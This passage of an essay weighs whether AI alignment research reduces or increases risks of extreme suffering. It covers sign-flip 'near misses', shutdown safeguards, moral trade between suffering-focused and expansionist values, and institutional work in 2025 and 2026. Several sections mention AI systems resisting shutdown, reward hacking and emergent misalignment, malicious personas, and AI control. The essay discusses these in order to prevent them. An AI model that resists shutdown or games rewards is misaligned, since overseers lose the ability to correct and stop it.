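| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Tomasik stresses that his curve shows only near-miss risk, not other suffering. The last two columns show why that omission matters. If near misses are no worse on average than alien futures, every improvement in research reduces suffering, because an aligned AI would prevent most of the suffering that an alien one creates as a by-product. If near misses are three times as bad, a moderate amount of research leads to more suffering than none.

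Even then, expansionists would want the research. Going from a little research to a moderate amount adds 0.32 units of expected suffering and raises the chance of an aligned future by 16 percentage points. That is worthwhile for anyone who thinks an aligned future outweighs more than 2 units of suffering. An expansionist who hopes for millions of flourishing galaxies would easily accept this trade, but someone who counts only suffering would refuse it.

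### Which side of the peak?

In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, a forum discussion from October 2021, the user steve2152 compared alignment to darts. The bullseye scores very highly, some parts of the board have large negative scores, and missing the board scores zero. If developers would otherwise miss the board, improving their aim could be harmful. But steve2152 expected them to hit it anyway, because they would want their AI to have a human-like idea of suffering, and in that case better aim should help. The person who had asked the question objected that even an AI certain to hit the board might become more interested in sentience as safety work improved, and create more beings that could suffer.

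*An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, a post on Baumann's website, gives an economic reason to agree with steve2152 about the board. A powerful AI that doesn't reliably do what its owners want is of little use to them, so companies will work on alignment whether or not altruists do. The left end of Tomasik's curve is therefore probably out of reach, which weakens the case for withholding alignment research. But commercial work alone might take the world only as far as the peak.

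Gloor and Baumann disagreed in the comments about how much trying to align AI adds to the danger. Gloor argued that the worst failures, which arguably account for most of the expected harm, would not arise if nobody had tried to align AI. Baumann was less sure, because a completely misaligned AI might also create suffering as a by-product or fight with aligned AIs. He added that even if alignment efforts had made near misses possible, further efforts might make them less likely.

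### Gloor's verdict

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor judges alignment work "roughly neutral or slightly positive" for downside-focused views if researchers focus little on the worst failures, and strongly positive if they focus heavily on them. He thinks the trade-off is most likely good for people who give roughly equal weight to reaching utopia and avoiding dystopia.

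The table's example assumes that precautions reduce the average suffering in a near miss from 3 units to 0.5. With a moderate amount of research, this lowers expected suffering from 1.66 units to 0.61, compared with 1 unit if there is no research. In 2016, Gloor suggested that researchers solve the worst problems first, so that later progress would be unlikely to lead to a terrible near miss. Tomasik also thinks people who worry about near misses can achieve more by promoting research on avoiding them than by changing the total amount of alignment research.

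Gloor is optimistic partly because he expects many researchers to choose robust methods anyway, since the problem is unfamiliar and complex. AIs that accept correction, for example, would give people more time to spot flaws. In a comment on Baumann's website, he called most of the ideas in his own 2016 paper inapplicable and too "clumsy" compared with the most promising alignment approaches. He preferred research on bargaining and threats, on surrogate goals, and on using AI for a few decisive tasks without fully specifying human values.

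### Whether anyone can know

Other writers doubt that anyone can tell whether alignment work reduces suffering overall. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* calls even technical alignment "fraught", because it may make AI easier to misuse or lead to an AI that carries out its instructions perversely. jonleighton and david-veldran warn that aligning AI with present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent. If they are right, suffering is well above zero even at the right end of the curve.

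In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can justify a verdict either way. AI control, for example, tries to stop AIs from doing damage even if their goals are bad. To know that this work is good overall, people would have to know that the outcome it prevents is worse than whatever replaces it. They would also have to know that the work makes that outcome less likely, since it might instead make companies complacent.

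DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with deliberately wild guesses. Control work might change the chance that rogue AIs settle space by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points, and the chance that benevolent humans do so by anything from −0.5 to +1 points. Suppose the benevolent future is worth 1 and the rogue one −0.5, and ignore all other futures. The effect of the work then lies between

−0.005 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = −0.01

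and

0.01 − 0.02 × (−0.5) = +0.02

Under DiGiovanni's rule, one option is better than another only if it is better on every reasonable estimate, so neither option here counts as better. The rule applies to any view that weighs everyone's interests impartially. If the rule is right, expansionists can't appeal to the long-run good to justify alignment research either.

The rule is very strict, because one reasonable estimate on which the work does harm is enough to block a verdict. In the 2021 discussion, steve2152 had answered a similar worry by imagining two equally skilled teams learning a new board game. One team studies the rules for an hour and the other throws them away. Most people would bet on the first team, even though its plans might backfire. The comparison is convincing for narrow questions, such as whether checking for sign errors makes them rarer, but much less so for alignment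 research as a whole, because the teams, unlike alignment researchers, know what counts as winning and soon find out who has won.

Suffering reducers take the problem seriously in their own work. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk announced research on when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks. In its review of that year, it said it wanted tools for judging whether its own projects might make things worse.

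Researchers could test part of the factual dispute by stopping alignment training at several points and studying how the unfinished models go wrong. If later failures were rarer but more often involved distorted ideas of human welfare, that would fit Tomasik's curve. If later failures were also milder, suffering reducers would have much less to fear from further research. The Center on Long-Term Risk already studies how spite and sadism emerge in language models, and this work could show how bad the worst failures might be. This research would not settle how much suffering to accept for a better chance of a flourishing future.

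### Ambition and delay

Gloor suggests first building low-impact AI that stabilizes the world and prevents arms races but does not fully represent human values. This would give people more time and reduce the risk of an AI whose values are partly reversed. An expansionist could object that such an AI would never fill galaxies with flourishing lives. If development stopped there, the best possible outcome would be a small paradise.

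A temporary delay is far less bad by expansionist values. Even at Bostrom's estimate of 10^14 potential lives lost every second, the loss has to be compared with the size of the whole future. If each year of delay reduces the value of a good future by one part in a billion, a 100-year delay reduces it by one part in ten million. With a 30% chance of success, that delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance by more than 0.000003 percentage points. Gloor similarly thinks that the time a civilisation loses by having to rebuild after a catastrophe hardly matters compared with the quality of the future it builds, unless the delay lasts millions of years.

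Some people with expansionist sympathies still oppose delay. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that the usual case for delay depends on assumptions that are not strictly utilitarian, but accepts that waiting could be justified if misaligned AI is expected to cause immense suffering. Another forum essay, *A reflection on the posts I have written in the last few months*, argues that future AIs might create as much moral value as humans, or more. Someone who believes this would think less value is lost if AIs replace humanity, so avoiding near misses may be one of their few reasons to wait.

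For most expansionists, the greater danger is that a temporary limit becomes permanent. Suppose a period of low-impact AI would raise the chance of success from 30% to 40%, but might never end. If r is the chance that it never ends, expansionists gain only if

0.4 × (1 − r) > 0.3

which means r has to be below 25%. A strict suffering reducer would not mind if the period lasted forever. The two could therefore agree to start it and still disagree about when to stop. An expansionist would want to move on once further waiting did little for the chance of success, while a suffering reducer would want to wait until the risk of the worst near misses was extremely small.

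It is also unclear whether low-impact AI could do what Gloor wants. An AI that stopped every developer from joining an arms race would have an enormous impact, even if its operators approved each step. Delay could also give more developers time to catch up, and having many rival AIs might lead to more of the conflicts and threats that suffering reducers fear.

#### Why short timelines make the conflict worse

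Gloor expects the two families to agree on most alignment work unless researchers come to believe that powerful AI is close. If there is plenty of time, work on foundations helps both because it raises the chance of success and reveals unexpected ways to fail. If there is little time, researchers may have to choose between an ambitious attempt and a limited one. The next table uses invented probabilities. Both people in it value extinction at 0 and a good future at 1, but one values the worst near miss at −1 and the other at −100.

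| Time and plan | Good future | Worst near miss | Value if the near miss is −1 | Value if it is −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, ambitious AI | 10% | 1% | **0.09** | −0.90 |
| One year, limited AI | 2% | 0.01% | 0.02 | **0.01** |
| Ten years, ambitious AI | 20% | 1% | 0.19 | −0.80 |
| Ten years, limited AI first | 30% | 0.01% | **0.30** | **0.29** |

If they have ten years, both people choose the limited AI because it leaves time for a careful attempt at a good future. If they have only one, a rival may act before anyone can make that attempt, so the expansionist gambles on the ambitious AI and the suffering reducer doesn't.

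The two sides have the same moral disagreement in both cases, and only the facts differ. Developers could narrow the factual part of the dispute by testing whether limited AIs can do stabilising work, such as checking that companies keep to an agreement on training, and how much these AIs need to know about human preferences to do it well. If limited AIs could do such work soon, even a short timeline might allow a plan that both sides prefer.

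### Extinction or survival as the fallback

Several of the safeguards in earlier sections, including the decoy term, replace a hellish outcome with extinction. Expansionists would much prefer a failure that humanity survives, since people could then try again. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* makes a more general argument for survival, which is that the most extreme outcomes largely determine the expected value of the future, and agents are more likely to aim for good things than bad ones. Near misses weaken this argument somewhat, because they are attempts to aim for good things that go wrong.

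Trying again troubles suffering reducers because every attempt carries a new risk of a near miss. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of a good future, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst near miss, and a 50% chance of a failure that triggers the safeguard. In the remaining cases, everyone dies. If the safeguard also kills everyone, there is only one attempt, so the odds stay the same. If it shuts the AI down and people keep trying at the same odds, the overall chances of a good future and of the worst near miss both double, to 60% and 2 in 10,000.

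Shutdown therefore adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a good future and 0.01 points to the chance of the worst near miss. It is the better safeguard unless someone considers that near miss more than 3,000 times as bad as the good future is good. Even a person who counts only suffering might choose shutdown if the AI's takeover would cause suffering. In the example, shutdown turns about 30% of all futures from paperclip outcomes into good ones. If the good future contains no suffering, shutdown reduces expected suffering as long as a paperclip outcome contains at least a 3,000th as much suffering as the worst near miss.

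The example assumes that later attempts are as safe as the first. People might learn from a failure and do better, but a failure that wrecked civilisation could make the next attempt more dangerous. Gloor puts the chance that a large nuclear or biological catastrophe would delay space colonisation rather than prevent it at about 80 to 93%. He thinks it more likely than not that the rebuilt civilisation would be worse than the present one at handling the risks of suffering, though he is not very confident.

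#### Leaving the decision to later generations

Some people argue that humanity should survive because later generations will know more about ethics and can decide not to colonise space if they conclude that preventing suffering matters most. Gloor replies that this adds little protection for suffering-focused values, because thoughtful people who are willing to change their minds would avoid most terrible futures anyway. He sees the danger in futures where such people lose control. He still gives the argument some weight, because later generations may discover something that changes everyone's view of the risks.

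Another participant in the 2021 discussion thought the case for survival was stronger. They argued that because nobody can predict the effects of their actions well, the best option even for suffering-focused people is a "vigilant Long Reflection", a period in which humanity thinks carefully before doing anything irreversible. The size of the disagreement between the two sides depends mostly on how likely such a period is, and Gloor doesn't consider it even the most likely outcome.

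#### Designs that suit both

A safeguard that shuts the AI down and leaves people in charge comes closest to satisfying both families. It also fits the separation principle, because the AI needs a way to stop but no description of a good or bad life. If an error reversed the instruction, the AI would resist shutdown, which could be fatal but would not give it the goal of making anyone suffer.

The two sides would find it harder to agree on an AI that kept people alive under its own protection. Such an AI would need a definition of an acceptable life, and if that definition were slightly wrong, the safeguard could itself cause a near miss. Armstrong's utility function, which would lead to a different excellent future if its sign flipped, would satisfy both sides if developers could write it.

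Shutdown works only if it happens before the AI can prevent it. Developers could measure how reliably their models stop when told to in the middle of a long task, including when stopping means giving up a large reward. They could also plant known errors in a model's goals and record how often, in simulation, the safeguard triggers before the model does serious harm. If shutdown often came too late, developers would still need a safeguard for an AI that nobody could stop, and the two families would again have to choose between extinction and a future in which people live at the AI's mercy.

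## Turning the overlap into joint action

A suffering reducer and an expansionist can both want an AI that shuts down reliably, and neither has to care why the other wants it. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) calls this kind of agreement a local alliance and gives the example of a utilitarian and a Hindu who promote vegetarianism together for different reasons.

A moral trade is an exchange that is possible only because the parties' moral views differ. Ord imagines Victoria, a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat, and both think the world is better for it.

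If people with suffering-focused values and people with expansionist values agree on a safeguard against near misses, they can simply build it. A side that wants more protection than the other may have to offer something in return.

### What the two sides could exchange

Tomasik (2013) suggests a trade in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. He has serious reservations about space colonisation but is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it a lot. In return, he hopes they will maintain safeguards against future suffering.

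Tomasik's main example shows why both sides can gain from compromise. Deep ecologists and animal welfarists are equally likely to control the first artificial general intelligence. The ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, while the welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each group values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects. Tomasik supposes this deal is worth 60 to each side.

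Some people would refuse any such deal. For example, if someone believed that the value of a happy brain grew with the square of its size, they would expect half the universe's matter to produce only a quarter of the possible value. A 50% chance of getting all the matter would have twice the expected value. Tomasik thinks people with values like this are rare.

A trade over near misses could be much smaller. Suppose expansionists at an AI company plan to spend two team-years on near misses, but suffering reducers want them to spend five. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each side gains or loses compared with the original plan.

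| Change to the plan | Expansionists | Suffering reducers |
|---|---|---|
| The company moves three team-years from other alignment work to near misses | −2 | +6 |
| Suffering reducers pay for extra alignment research | +4 | −3 |
| Both changes | +2 | +3 |

Neither side would make its own change for nothing, but both gain from making the two together.

### Paying for what would have happened anyway

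If the company would have spent the extra three team-years on near misses anyway, the suffering reducers lose 3 and gain nothing. Ord uses the term "counterfactual trust" for confidence that the other side would not have acted without the deal. Contracts can't provide it, and people may not know what they themselves would have done. He thinks the problem is smallest when a deal covers a short period, such as a year, and the parties trust each other's judgement. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) adds that it is especially hard to tell whether a large organisation or government has made a real concession.

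Neither side can gain much in a negotiation by offering a safeguard that both want. An expansionist, for example, can't credibly threaten to skip a sign check that protects the future she hopes for. The two sides can still bargain over how many people work on near misses, how soon they start and how low the risk has to be before they move on to something else.

Near-miss research may be more useful as a cause that both sides agree to fund instead of opposing each other. Ord describes two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000 to a campaign on gun control, one for it and one against. The donations would largely cancel out, so they give the money to Oxfam instead. Suppose an expansionist is about to spend $1,000 promoting space colonisation and a suffering reducer is about to spend $1,000 opposing it. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, the two donations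 together are worth as much to each of them as

$1,000 − $500 = $500

for their own campaign. They should both prefer to give the $2,000 to near-miss research if a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own campaign.

A website called Repledge planned to arrange such swaps between Republican and Democratic donors before the 2012 US presidential election. It closed before arranging any, presumably because of unresolved legal questions about political donations. Ord knows of nothing that would stop a similar site for causes outside elections.

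Funding a shared cause can also free up money for things one side opposes, as *Counterfactual Trust* points out. Suppose near-miss research can use only $1 million a year and expansionists would have provided all of it. If a suffering reducer gives $200,000, the expansionists can spend the $200,000 they save on promoting space colonisation.

### Why a project both sides want might get no money

Suppose a near-miss project costs 10, and each side values it as much as 6 spent on its own next-best project. Either side would lose 4 by paying for the whole project, so neither would fund it alone. If they split the cost, each pays 5 and gains 1.

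An equal split isn't always possible. If the project costs 10 and is worth 9 to suffering reducers and 2 to expansionists, it is worth more than it costs, but expansionists won't pay 5 for something they value at 2. Both sides gain if suffering reducers pay 8.5 and expansionists pay 1.5. If the project were worth 12 to suffering reducers, they would have reason to fund it alone, and expansionists would benefit without paying.

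Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses the term "moral public good" for something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Everyone who wants it gets it whether or not they paid, so each person would rather let others pay.

Two well-organised groups could solve this by signing an agreement, but it is harder if each side is 100 people who decide separately. In the first example, the project is then worth 0.06 to each person, and a fair share of the cost is 0.05. If the project shrinks in proportion to the missing money, someone who pays nothing saves 0.05 and loses only

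0.06 / 200 = 0.0003

Governments usually deal with free-riding by collecting taxes. Forethought is fairly pessimistic about relying on social pressure, which probably works best in communities of up to a few thousand people. It also finds it surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that prevent free-riding. For near misses, a law requiring every AI developer to run the same basic checks could serve the same purpose as a tax.

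Rivalry between the sides makes shared work even less attractive. *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* imagines two clubs that promote rival text editors at the same fair. An hour spent publicising the fair brings 10 sign-ups to each club, while an hour spent on a club's own booth brings it 15 and the rival none. Each club counts a sign-up for its rival as the loss of half a sign-up of its own. If both work on publicity, each scores 20 − 10 = 10, and if both work on their booths, each scores 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. But whatever the other club does, a club scores 10 more by working on its own booth, so both choose their booths and end up worse off. The clubs have more reason to cooperate if they will meet again next year, because each can then stop helping a rival that doesn't help in return. Suffering reducers and expansionists have a similar reason to cooperate, because they also deal with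 each other repeatedly.

#### Does this explain the neglect?

In 2016, Gloor described fail-safe AI work as neglected, even though avoiding vast amounts of future suffering is a priority under many moral views. The example with 200 people shows how this could happen, since each person could sincerely want the project and still leave it to the others.

However, Gloor's paper gives an explanation other than free-riding for why his own organisation, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, had not singled out these measures earlier. The organisation was too focused on whether AI safety as a whole was good for suffering reducers.

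A mismatch between motivation and skills may be another reason. Gloor later argued that suffering reducers had taken up these risks because of the stakes, but that alignment researchers were better placed to find practical ways to reduce them. If so, the most motivated people did not have the most relevant expertise. Expansionists may also value the work so little that, even counting its value to both sides, it isn't worth the resources it would take.

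A matching offer would help distinguish these explanations. A donor could promise to pay half the cost of a near-miss project if others paid the rest. If free-riding is the main obstacle, the offer should attract money from people who had been waiting for others to pay. If the obstacle is a shortage of good proposals or of people able to carry them out, the offer should make little difference.

### What people have endorsed

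Gloor's 2016 paper claims that fail-safe measures are positive, or at worst "unobjectionable", for virtually all other value systems. This is reasonable for a sign check but less accurate for a safeguard that ends in extinction, which people who value the survival of consciousness above everything else would oppose. People may also not object to a project but still be unwilling to pay for it.

Yudkowsky's proposal of hyperexistential separation is better evidence of convergence, because he is not suffering-focused and did not offer it as a concession to anyone. But he gave up little by publishing the principle on a web page, so the proposal doesn't show how much an expansionist would give up to follow it.

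Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, looks for priorities that nearly everyone concerned with the long-term future can share. He worries that people who discuss only their disagreements will miss chances to help each other. His list includes:

- concern for all sentient beings, including those in the future
- compromise instead of large-scale conflict
- careful reflection before developing powerful technologies
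- political systems that keep malevolent leaders from gaining permanent power

Baumann gives work on AI safety and governance as a prime example of the third priority, but he does not single out near misses. Preventing them may be firmer common ground than AI safety as a whole. Suffering reducers disagree about whether general alignment research reduces suffering, but that doubt does not apply to a check that only makes sign flips rarer.

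Gloor has since urged alignment researchers to look for ways to reduce s-risks, and included hyperexistential separation among the design principles they could pursue. He compared people who want a vast future to parents who want many children. Just as the parents should take reasonable care that none of their children is predictably unhappy, expansionists should take reasonable precautions against creating enormous suffering. Because this argument is based on responsibility, it could appeal to expansionists who see little gain for themselves in near-miss work.

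### Acting under moral uncertainty

Many people don't hold firmly to either family of values. Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* recommends that people who are unsure support a mixture of projects, most of them valuable from both perspectives. One of these is AI safety, perhaps with special attention to the worst failures.

Even a small amount of doubt can change which project someone prefers. Suppose a near-miss safeguard scores 4 on an expansionist view and 10 on a suffering-focused one, while ordinary alignment research scores 5 and 0. A convinced expansionist chooses the research. Someone who gives the suffering-focused view a probability of q chooses the safeguard if

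4 × (1 − q) + 10 × q > 5 × (1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9%.

This calculation assumes that both views' scores are on the same scale, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of the three views shows that the choice of scale can change the answer enormously. Gloor mentions an alternative called a moral parliament, in which each view gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain over what to do. A few suffering-focused delegates might trade their votes on other questions for strong near-miss safeguards.

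He also proposes a rule for whole communities. Everyone would support projects that are good according to all commonly held views, instead of each person trying to settle population ethics alone. They would weight each view by how likely people are to adopt it after long reflection. Someone who is unsure which view is right has no reason to seek an advantage for one at another's expense, which would make cooperation much easier.

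The Center on Long-Term Risk also gives reasons to cooperate that do not depend on doubt, including reputation, gratitude and the value of a general habit of helping others when it requires little sacrifice. It asks people who want to colonise space to put more effort into making colonisation humane than into making it more likely.

### Institutions in 2025 and 2026

The best recent example of joint progress came from separate motives rather than a bargain. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center led work on inoculation prompts because it considers malicious AI personas an especially worrying kind of alignment failure for s-risks. Anthropic, which has ordinary commercial reasons to want well-behaved models, found that the same technique helped prevent reward hacking and the emergent misalignment it causes.

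The Center planned to continue its research on personas and safe Pareto improvements in 2026. It was trying to raise $400,000 and wanted to hire up to three more empirical researchers. The review does not mention near misses or hyperexistential separation by name, and the work closest to those topics is on malicious personas.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's institutional donors include funders with broader aims, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to its *Transparency* page, updated in October 2026. Their support shows that work on s-risks can attract money from outside the suffering-focused community. It is weaker evidence that they are interested in near misses, because much of the Center's research concerns conflict between AIs.

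The Center on Long-Term Risk had also begun drafting policies on safe Pareto improvements to propose to AI companies, and planned to turn them into concrete requests during 2026. It did not report that any company had adopted one. Its review does not establish whether any major developer's safety policy covers outcomes worse than extinction.

A policy that covered near-miss failures would need more than limits on dangerous capabilities, because a sign flip can make a model far more dangerous without making it more capable. The policy could require developers to run sign checks and test models for spite before releasing them. Suffering reducers and expansionists could ask for both measures together without either side having to offer the other anything in return.
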